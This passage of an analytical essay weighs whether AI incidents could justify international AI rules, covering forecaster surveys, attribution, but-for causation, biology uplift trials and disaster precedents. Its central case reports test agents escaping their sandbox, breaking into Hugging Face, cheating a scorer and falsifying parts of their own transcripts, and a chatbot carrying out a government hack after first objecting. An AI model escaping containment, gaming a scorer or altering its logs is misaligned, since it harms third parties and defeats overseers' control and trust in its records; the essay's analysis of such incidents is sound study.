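This need not be stubbornness. Predicting an existential catastrophe is a much stronger claim than the danger premise. A sceptic could see AI kill 10,000 people, accept that AI can cause grave harm, and still think extinction by 2100 very unlikely. The estimates also account for how people would respond. The concerned group's estimate fell to 17% in the one-hour version of the two disasters, probably because many expected governments to act. Small changes may also matter for policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1%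 chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

Participants may also have imagined different events for the same question. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who expects AI to be safe will picture a harmless case that only technically meets the description. One sceptic said the evaluators' finding about the AI's abilities might amount to "Yes, but only barely". A more detailed description leaves less room for different interpretations.

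The one-hour question about two disasters was more detailed. It counted only harm that an AI caused by acting on its own or that would have been impossible without major advances in AI, so it required a large counterfactual contribution from AI. The sceptics' estimate was four times higher than in the ten-minute version, but the extra time to think may explain the increase just as well as the added detail.

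Whether the evaluators' finding would appear by 2030 was the best question for bringing the groups together, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Most of this narrowing would come from the finding not appearing, which would reassure the concerned group. If it did appear, the gap between that pair's estimates would widen from about 23 percentage points to 30.

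Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. If superforecasters came to see at least a 5% risk, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1%. If leading researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) halved their estimates, the concerned group would lower its estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. An investigation may therefore persuade only the people who already trust the investigators.

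Such modest movement is common when opponents in a scientific dispute work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers who had taken part in such projects said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Newer surveys

More recent surveys mostly cover what people believe rather than what would change their minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about why they disagree and warned that the online debate was becoming tribal, with insults such as "doomer".

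The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first repeat of a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. For its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chances of a smaller AI disaster and of a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, and predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Repeating questions like these can show that opinions have moved, but it is harder to tell which event moved them.

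One small survey measured a change directly. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about the dangers of AI, 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But these people had chosen to attend and were already worried, so we can infer little about opponents from the result.

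The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* may prove more useful. The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Surveying the same 111 people again would give a rare measurement of opinion before and after a real incident, though other events since July would also have influenced their answers.

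## Attribution: showing that an AI system did it

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it was confident that AI agents had carried out the attack. It did not know which model powered them, who was running them or whether anyone had ordered the attack. A reader that day could reasonably have thought a criminal gang was using AI as a tool. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the attack had come from a test it had lost control of, which changed the explanation for the attack but barely changed the evidence that AI was involved.

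Attributing an incident to AI therefore means answering three separate questions:

- Was an AI system involved?
- Did the AI choose the harmful steps, or was it following a person's instructions?
- Whose system was it?

An AI system's involvement is usually the easiest thing to establish, but it doesn't show whether the system chose to do what it did or who owned it. An agent that a thief told to steal may send a server the same commands as an agent that nobody told to steal. The server's owner can see the commands but not the instructions behind them.

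An AI *chose* a step if no person specified it, whether or not the AI had malice or feelings. Choice is a matter of degree. At OpenAI, people started the test and told the agents to break into software. But Wijk and colleagues report that, under the instructions, each agent had to use one particular flaw and would fail if it used another route. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many did receive assignments from other agents on the message board, and may have treated these as instructions. That makes it hard to say which agent chose what, but it doesn't mean that a person directed the attack.

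An AI's choice does not absolve the people around it. OpenAI's agents chose to attack another company, but OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that got out of control and spread across the early internet. The Act mostly punishes intentional intrusion, so a prosecutor would probably have to show what a person at OpenAI intended, not only what the agents did.

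Ownership can mean who built the model or who was running it. OpenAI did both, but when a criminal uses a commercial chatbot, the builder and the user are different. Ownership can also be the most politically important fact about an incident. Schneier thought there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face.

### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Main weakness |
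|---|---|---|---|
| Records of prompts, reasoning and actions | The developer, if the model runs on its computers | Involvement, choice and ownership | The developer may not keep or release them |
| Traces on the victim's systems | The victim | What the intruder did, and when | They rarely reveal who gave the instructions |
| Speed and volume of activity | The victim, and companies whose services the intruder used | That software did the work | The software need not be AI |
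| An admission | The developer | Ownership | It is usually voluntary and may be incomplete |

The developer's records are the best evidence of whether the AI chose its actions, because they include what people told it to do. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning and about 1.2 million message board entries. Outsiders could not get this material without OpenAI's consent. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, but OpenAI would not say when it would publish them. Its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before.

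Hugging Face concluded from its own reconstruction that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents' written reasoning, released later, showed that they were more interested in the scorer. The same break-in fits either motive, so the victim's evidence alone could not have shown which one was right.

Investigators can still learn a lot from traces on the victim's systems. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company was partly lucky, because the agents had left logs on an outside machine they were using as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of them while fighting the intrusion. It then matched the logged actions with records from its own platform.

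Speed was one of the first signs that Hugging Face was dealing with a machine. The intruder performed thousands of actions over a weekend from many short-lived virtual computers, faster than any human team could type. But speed alone doesn't show that an AI was involved, since the Morris worm also spread at machine speed, decades before AI agents existed. Flexibility is probably a better sign of AI, because an agent tries another approach when something blocks it, while a simple script repeats itself. Neither sign shows whether a person ordered the attack.

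OpenAI's admission settled whose agents they were, and three matches between its findings and Hugging Face's support it. The first was the stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled when OpenAI got in touch (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI also reported that Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's internal software service, and an account on another company's platform that the agents had used to store files. All three matches would be a remarkable coincidence if the two companies had been investigating different incidents. Anyone who suspects a publicity stunt would have to believe that Hugging Face took part in it.

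The network name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway. Without that clue, attribution would have depended largely on OpenAI coming forward, and Booth reported that no law required it to. California and New York have passed laws that make large AI companies disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that its models were not involved in a smaller incident.

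### Models that leave no developer record

An open-weight model can run on anyone's computers, and its developer then has no record of what it did. Hugging Face turned to such a model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and pointed out that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems as a result.

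An attacker can get the same privacy. If the attack on Hugging Face had come from an open-weight model, as the company at first thought possible, no developer would have had records to search, and probably no one would have admitted responsibility. The evidence of who gave the orders would have been on the attacker's own machines, which police would have had to find and seize, possibly in a country that refused to help.

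Supporters of international rules worry about open-weight models partly because no single country can control them, but incidents involving these models will often be the hardest to attribute. Opponents can truthfully say that most well-documented incidents involve a few large companies whose own governments could regulate them, but that may partly reflect which companies keep records.

### Records that an agent can change

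Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts reviewed. All of these falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often for ordinary technical reasons.

A log is much weaker evidence if the system it describes can edit it. Investigators need to compare it with records the agents could not reach, such as a victim's or internet provider's logs. To fake records that agree, an agent would have had to falsify both in the same way. A gap in an agent's own log is weak evidence that it did nothing.

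In the Hugging Face breach, this problem only slightly weakens the evidence of involvement and ownership, because the victim held matching records. It weakens the evidence of choice more, because the prompts and the agents' reasoning came from OpenAI alone. The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which makes it more credible as evidence. Future agents may be different, especially if they learn that investigators read it.

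### Four cases compared

| Case | Was AI involved? | Did it choose the harmful steps? | Whose system was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, during a test that people had started | OpenAI built and ran it |
| Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Yes | Some of them, on behalf of a human attacker | Anthropic and OpenAI built the models; the attacker is unknown |
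| Minnesota water utilities, July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Technology outages, November 2026 | At most indirectly | No sign that it did | None identified |

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the breach in Mexico because the attacker was careless. While searching the internet for traces of hackers, the company found long conversations between the attacker and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of government data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

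These conversations are direct evidence that a person chose the crime and Claude chose some of the steps. The attacker picked the Mexican tax authority as a target and asked Claude to find ways in. Claude objected at first, warning that instructions to delete logs were "red flags", but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. It also wrote reports in which it told the attacker which systems to go after next.

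Other parts of the story are less certain. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) describes one attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* describes a small group. Gambit said the attacker got further help from ChatGPT, but OpenAI said its tools had refused to help. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its network. Sceptics may also notice that Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

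However, Gambit probably didn't invent the attack. Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, as did OpenAI. HEAL Security reports that Dragos, an industrial security firm, examined more than 350 items from the attacker's infrastructure at Gambit's request. Dragos confirmed a serious intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, where the attacker also tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment.

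The evidence of AI involvement in the Mexican case is strong, perhaps as strong as in the Hugging Face breach. But an opponent of international rules can accept all of it and still say that a criminal used a new tool. The Mexican case is good evidence that AI helps criminals and much weaker evidence for the danger premise, which is about harm outside human control.

In Minnesota, the harm was easy to see, but no public evidence showed that AI was involved. On July 26 and 27, a few days after OpenAI's admission, a coordinated cyberattack targeted more than 30 water systems in the state (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'*). In the town of Braham, a pump stopped and officials asked some 1,700 residents to save water. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states.

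*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes simple attacks on devices that were open to the internet, including some that still had their factory passwords. Either an AI agent or a moderately skilled person could do this. The Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, although the government had not officially blamed anyone by mid-August. It also reported that President Trump blamed Minnesota's state government instead.

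The lack of evidence for AI in Minnesota is little reassurance, because there was little chance of finding any. State officials told McLaughlin that they still had a lot of work to do before they could see what was happening on local systems. If the attackers ran a model privately, its records would be on their own machines, though the developer of a commercial model might notice them using it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had caught suspected Chinese state hackers using Claude against about 30 targets around the world. Even proof of AI involvement in Minnesota might not turn many people against AI, since in wartime people would probably direct most of their anger at Iran.

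The outages of November 2026 show how quickly people can suspect AI. Within about a week, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Mathis (2026) asked in a headline, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* The Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other bad actors had caused them.

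AI may still have played an indirect part. AI tools are finding software flaws faster than before, so companies hurry to patch them, and a hurried patch can break something else. In such a case the AI only found the flaw, and people decided how quickly to install the patch and how carefully to test it, though someone could still call the failure "AI-driven". If a supporter of international rules cited the outages as a case of AI out of control, the evidence would not support the claim, and opponents would have good reason to doubt the next one.

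### Why a pandemic would be especially hard to attribute

Investigators might never show that AI had anything to do with an AI-assisted pandemic, even though it would be severe and many people imagine it would settle the argument. Scientists often struggle to establish where a pandemic came from at all. The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and so is the geographic origin of the 1918 influenza.

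Even if scientists established that someone had engineered a virus, neither its genes nor the patients it infected would show whether that person had learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Investigators of a cyberattack at least have digital traces on the affected computers to examine.

Investigators would naturally check the developer's records, but developers don't keep every conversation indefinitely. They are most likely to keep the ones that their safety systems flag as dangerous, and systems that had failed to stop a conversation might also have failed to flag it. Even if the conversation survived, someone at the company would have to connect it with the outbreak, and the company would have to be willing to report something that could ruin it. If the culprit had used an open-weight model in private, the developer would have no record of the conversation.

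The best chance of attribution would be to find the culprit. A seized computer might contain the culprit's conversations with the AI, much as the Mexican attacker's turned up online. These could show that AI was involved and which company built it. But they would probably also show a person asking for help with mass murder, so opponents could say that the AI had followed instructions. Finding the culprit could also take years, while governments would make their main decisions about the pandemic in its first few weeks.

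## Counterfactual contribution: whether it would have happened anyway

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. If not, the act was a cause. The same *but-for test* works for an AI incident. Someone can accept that an AI system did the damage and still learn little from it if they think a person or an ordinary program would have done the same damage.

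Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI, so the answer has to be a probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the *probability of necessity* as the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

### From a ratio to a probability

Suppose that attackers without AI would break into 10 of 100 similar companies in a year, and that attackers with AI break into 15. The risk with AI divided by the risk without it is the *relative risk*, or RR, which here is 1.5. Ten of the 15 breaches would have happened anyway. If we pick one of the 15 at random, the chance that AI was necessary for it is 5 in 15, or 33%. If attackers with AI broke into 40 companies, RR would be 4 and the chance would be 30 in 40, or 75%. In general:

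probability of necessity = 1 − 1/RR

(RR is not the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. It compares how often harm occurs, not how probable some evidence is.)

The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning the cases with and without AI are otherwise alike. If the most skilled criminals are also the first to adopt AI, they would have broken into more companies than other criminals even without it, and the ratio will overstate AI's contribution.

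The second assumption is that AI never prevents a harm that would otherwise have occurred. This is doubtful, because defenders use AI too. Suppose AI defences saved five of the original 10 companies, while attackers with AI broke into 10 others. The total is still 15 and RR is still 1.5, but AI was now necessary for 10 of the 15 breaches, or 67%. Tian and Pearl show that without the second assumption, the formula gives only a minimum.

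Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as the threshold for legal responsibility, because the probability of necessity (the probability that the harm would not have happened without the cause) is then above 50%, which meets the "more probable than not" standard. Tian and Pearl call this threshold a conservative reading of the standard, provided there is no confounding.

Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather. Heatwaves happened before people burned fossil fuels, so any particular one might have happened without climate change. Scientists therefore simulate the climate many times with and without human influence and count how often such a heatwave occurs. In 2004, Peter Stott and colleagues concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003. A doubled risk (an RR of 2) gives a probability of necessity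 of 50%.

The result depends on how scientists define the event. "A hot summer in Europe" and "a summer at least as hot as 2003" give different ratios, as do "a breach of Hugging Face" and "a breach of Hugging Face by hundreds of attackers in one weekend".

The parallel is imperfect because climate models rest on well-understood physics, and nobody has an equally good model of what hackers would have done. But AI researchers have one advantage: they can run the same AI again under different conditions. After the Hugging Face breach, however, Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

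### Without the AI, but with what instead?

The but-for test requires a comparison, and people rarely say which one they mean. Four comparisons give quite different answers for the Hugging Face breach.

| What replaces the AI | Would the breach have happened? | How large the AI's contribution looks |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No, though someone else might have broken in another time | Almost total |
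| An older model | Probably less likely | Probably large, but uncertain |
| A skilled human team | It could have, given weeks and a motive | Small in ability, large in speed |
| The same AI behind adequate safeguards | Very unlikely | Hard to separate from the missing safeguards |

The comparison with no AI is the easiest to make but the least informative, because without AI agents OpenAI would have had nothing to test. It is more useful to ask whether somebody else would have broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the platform, where a criminal could have found them too. But the credentials weren't enough on their own, since the agents also had to find flaws in Hugging Face's servers.

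The best evidence on whether an older model would have done the same is indirect. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Training sometimes rewarded them for it, so an earlier version would probably have been less inclined to look for a way out.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar in size to the research model, also provides a rough comparison. Its agents checked that exposed credentials worked, copied some private data and reproduced an attack that an agent running the research model had already worked out. One of them tried to get deeper into Hugging Face's systems but was denied access. But Sol powered only a small share of the agents, so it had far fewer chances to find something new.

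A skilled human team could probably have done what the agents did. According to Willison, Hugging Face acknowledged that a human attacker could have found and used the same exploits, and considered speed the key difference. The article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours work that would take a skilled person weeks.

The but-for test concerns what people *would* have done, as well as what they could have done. Security professionals taking the same evaluation would have known that they could go to prison for breaking into another company to find clues about the scoring. Criminals might have attacked Hugging Face for money, but that would have been a different incident with different consequences. AI's contribution looks small if the question is whether it gave the attacker new abilities, but much larger if the question is whether anyone else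 would have attacked Hugging Face that weekend.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary results, adding the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut the rate of such attempts to less than 1% of the original. If we treat the absence of these safeguards as the cause, RR is more than 100 and the probability of necessity is above 99%.

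That figure applies to one agent at a time, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If 10,000 agents each had a 1% chance of breaking out, independently of each other, at least one breakout would be practically certain. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.01%, the chance of at least one breakout would still be 63%. So safeguards that make a breakout 99% less likely for a single agent would prevent only about 37% of such incidents. They would probably have done better against the actual breach, which needed many agents to take part.

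OpenAI also found that another safeguard, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI's cyberattack filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside the scope of their investigation. Those filters would also have defeated the purpose of the test. The main safeguard a test like this needs is a sandbox the agents cannot escape.

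The right comparison depends on the rule under discussion. It is an older model if a treaty would stop companies from building models above some level of capability, and the same AI with certain safeguards if the treaty would require those safeguards. A supporter who compares the breach with a world without AI has not shown that either rule would have prevented it. An opponent's claim that skilled humans could have done the same doesn't show that the rules would fail, because nobody proposed them to stop human hackers.

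### Old methods and new scale

Many security specialists thought the agents' methods were old and stoppable. Constantin wrote that the attacker looked less like a mastermind and more like a bear. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussing the accounts the agents had used on other online services, said it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open".

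The description of the methods seems mostly right, but it is little help in judging whether the incidents would have happened without AI. Smoking causes lung cancer, though people who have never smoked also get it. Smokers get it roughly 20 times as often, so there is about a 95% chance that a typical smoker with lung cancer would not have developed it without smoking. Similarly, if AI made ordinary break-ins four times as common, 75% of them would not have happened without it, even if every one used a method from a textbook.

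Hugging Face's own account suggests that the AI's contribution was scale. The company said that AI agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test, which makes ordinary weaknesses a bigger problem for defenders. A human attacker who needs a day to test each idea may give up after ten, while hundreds of agents can test thousands of ideas over a weekend and need only a few to work.

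Although the general techniques were familiar, the agents also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory, the internal software service where they had set up their message board. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Human researchers find such flaws too, so finding them shows skill rather than a new kind of attack.

Wijk and colleagues provide some evidence for a larger contribution. They concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A lone agent can't watch how the scorer checks its answer, because it stops running when it submits. In the clearest example, the agents got around this by leaving behind small programs that sent information to the message board when the scorer read the flag. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the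 command that ran the scorer.

But the milestones that Wijk and colleagues list concern cheating the scorer and building shared tools, rather than the break-in at Hugging Face. They add that without more experiments it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them.

The evidence is mixed on whether the break-in needed more than one agent. The agent that found the first working credentials also discovered how to extract files from a Hugging Face server. A different agent was the first to run its own commands on the company's machines, and others then divided up the work. Cooperation clearly made the attack faster, but a single persistent agent might also have succeeded.

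This finding is compatible with the claim about old methods, because Wijk and colleagues compared many agents with one agent, while the security specialists compared the agents with human hackers. A group of agents can achieve far more than any of its members and still do nothing that a good human team couldn't do.

### When a human failure was also necessary

The but-for test gives strange results when an event has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, because the house would have burned down without it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In such cases, American courts have often asked instead whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

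This happened on a small scale during OpenAI's test on July 9, when two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines meant to contain them. If either had failed, the other would still have succeeded. With so many agents trying similar things, perhaps no single agent was necessary for the breach, although the agents as a group were. The but-for test therefore makes more sense when applied to the model or the whole experiment than to an individual agent.

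More often, people argue about incidents in which a human failure and an AI action were both necessary. Both causes pass the but-for test, so each side can name the one it prefers. The Hugging Face breach would not have happened if OpenAI had acted on the early signs described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and kept the tests switched off. It also would not have happened if the agents had stayed within their instructions.

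Probabilities of necessity can add up to more than 100%. If the human failure and the agents' actions were each certainly necessary, each has a probability of necessity of 100%. People tend to assume that blame must add up to 100%, so that more for OpenAI means less for the AI. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes a commentary in which the journalist Casey Newton made a similar point about responsibility, that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour even though they don't fully control the models.

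*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) makes the strongest case for the human cause. Horatau, a security engineer, calls the breach a major operational failure. OpenAI gave all the supposedly isolated agents access to one shared service that was connected to the internet, and many agents used the same login. The first message board required no hacking, because any service that everyone can write to can serve as one. Yet despite the essay's title, Horatau attributes most of the abilities on display to both causes, describing them as "a joint property of the model and an environment it ran in".

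Both the AI agents and the access that a human left open contributed to the breach, so the human's role doesn't refute the claim that AI caused it. We can check this by changing one cause at a time. If OpenAI had given the same access to ordinary software that only downloads packages, nothing would have happened. If it had kept the agents but disconnected the shared service, they would have lost their main route to the internet.

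The agents also escaped through routes that nobody had knowingly left open. On July 5 and 6, after the first compromise of Artifactory, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes and removed the shared login from new experiments. By July 8, agents had found another way out through a then-unknown flaw. Horatau would answer that engineers should expect any single barrier to fail and build several. OpenAI's clean-up was also incomplete. On July 19, another of its internal models found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

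The security lapse is better evidence about how to prevent such an incident than about what caused it. If a standard precaution would have stopped the agents, that weakens the containment premise, because national law can require the precaution. A supporter of international rules can reply that people make mistakes like this constantly, that most do no harm because nothing is around to exploit them, and that capable agents make them more dangerous. Which argument is stronger depends on how reliably companies can contain their agents, and we can't judge that from one breach.

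### Measuring the contribution in advance

Researchers can also estimate AI's contribution before anything goes wrong. In an *uplift study*, they give some people access to AI, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do at a task that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Assigning people to the groups at random largely solves the problem of confounding.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' usual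 safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made people about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the formula, a ratio of 1.42 gives a probability of necessity of 30%. The top of the range gives 62%, and the bottom is consistent with AI being no help.

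The assumption that AI never prevents success is doubtful here too. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which may have caused some people to fail who would have succeeded without AI. If so, AI was necessary for a larger share of the successes than the formula gives.

AI did seem to help people get started. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

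The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, which were too high for both groups.

It is even weaker evidence about current models. Most participants' work relied on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have had more practice with them. In the study, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools built for biology make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and they warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

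Average results can also miss the people who matter most. A trial of typical beginners reveals little about a determined person with some training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another study from February 2026, took place entirely on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. Such a study is easier to repeat with a newer model because it doesn't need a laboratory. But it cannot show whether someone who gets the right answer could also carry out the procedure by hand, which many of Hong and colleagues' participants failed to do.

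If someone used a late-2026 model to help make a biological weapon, an opponent of international rules could cite the 2025 trial as evidence that the model probably made little difference. A supporter could fairly reply that the trial tested much weaker models. To avoid that argument, researchers would have to repeat the trial with each major new model, so that a recent estimate is available when an incident happens.

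## Severity and cross-border damage

An incident that was clearly caused by an AI system, and could not have happened without one, may still be too small or too local to justify a treaty. The more severe the harm, the harder it is to dismiss as minor, and the more is lost by failing to prevent it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an opponent expects international AI rules to cost the world economy $100 billion a year and to prevent one accident every ten years. This opponent would consider the rules worthwhile only if the accident would do more than $1 trillion of damage. A $1 billion accident wouldn't change the opponent's mind unless it convinced them that much bigger ones would follow.

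Cross-border damage shows a government that its own rules aren't enough to protect its people. Australia could pass the strictest AI law in the world and still be harmed by an accident that began in a laboratory in San Francisco or Shanghai.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) combines severity and a cross-border test in a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Most incidents qualify only if the harm is severe or catastrophic and countries have to work together to contain it. A few events, such as a developer losing control of its model, qualify before anyone is hurt. The cross-border test depends on who can contain the harm, so an incident with victims in ten countries would presumably fail it if one government could stop the harm alone.

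### What past disasters led to

| Event | Severity | Damage across borders | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, negligible radiation, no immediate deaths | Almost none | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Top accident rating; more than 300,000 people moved | Fallout across much of Europe | Two binding conventions within five months |
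| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | All major economies at once | New oversight body and bank rules, no treaty |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Top accident rating; more than 150,000 people evacuated | Little outside Japan | Non-binding action plan |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | About $8 billion in damage | 100 countries in a day | Clearer norms, no treaty |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Roughly 19 to 36 million excess deaths | The whole world | Binding but weak agreement in 2025 |

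The nuclear accidents are the easiest to compare because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with all three. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down but released very little radiation. About 140,000 people still left the area, after officials had contradicted each other and a film about a similar accident had opened 12 days earlier. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Foreign governments studied the American reports and improved their emergency plans. They had no reason to negotiate a treaty, because American regulators could fix what had gone wrong.

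The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl, and no treaty required it to. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Requiring such warnings took an agreement between countries, and by September 1986 governments had adopted one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on helping them respond.

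Neither convention limited how countries build or run reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does deal with that, came eight years after the Chernobyl accident and relies mostly on countries reviewing each other's reports. Chernobyl is therefore a good precedent for a quick treaty about warning other countries, but a weaker one for a quick treaty limiting AI development.

Fukushima had the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but most of the radioactive material that left Japan blew over the Pacific. Governments responded with a non-binding plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, but countries could not agree on it and settled for a declaration in 2015. Some countries responded much more strongly. Germany, where the accident did no physical damage, decided within months to close all its nuclear plants.

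The financial crisis hit every major economy at about the same time. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this gave governments a shared incentive to cooperate, and that experts' understanding of how the panic spread also helped. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act quickly. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers and agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Each country writes these rules into its own law, so the crisis shows that governments can coordinate quickly without a treaty. Poorer countries also suffered but had little influence over the new rules.

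COVID-19 did far more harm than any of the other events and harmed every country. Yet governments did not decide to negotiate a pandemic agreement until December 2021, and took more than three years to finish it. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and governments left the details of sharing dangerous pathogens for later. The dispute over where the virus came from increased suspicion between the United States and China. Once vaccines existed, rich countries also had a reason to secure their own supply first. The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease, killed fewer than 800 people and still led to a binding revision of the world's health regulations two years later.

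### What the cases can show

Existing institutions, rather than severity or cross-border damage, may explain why some disasters led to international governance. When the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, the IAEA already had Soviet and Western members and staff who could draft a treaty. The financial crisis strengthened bodies that mostly existed already. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that WannaCry led to so little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

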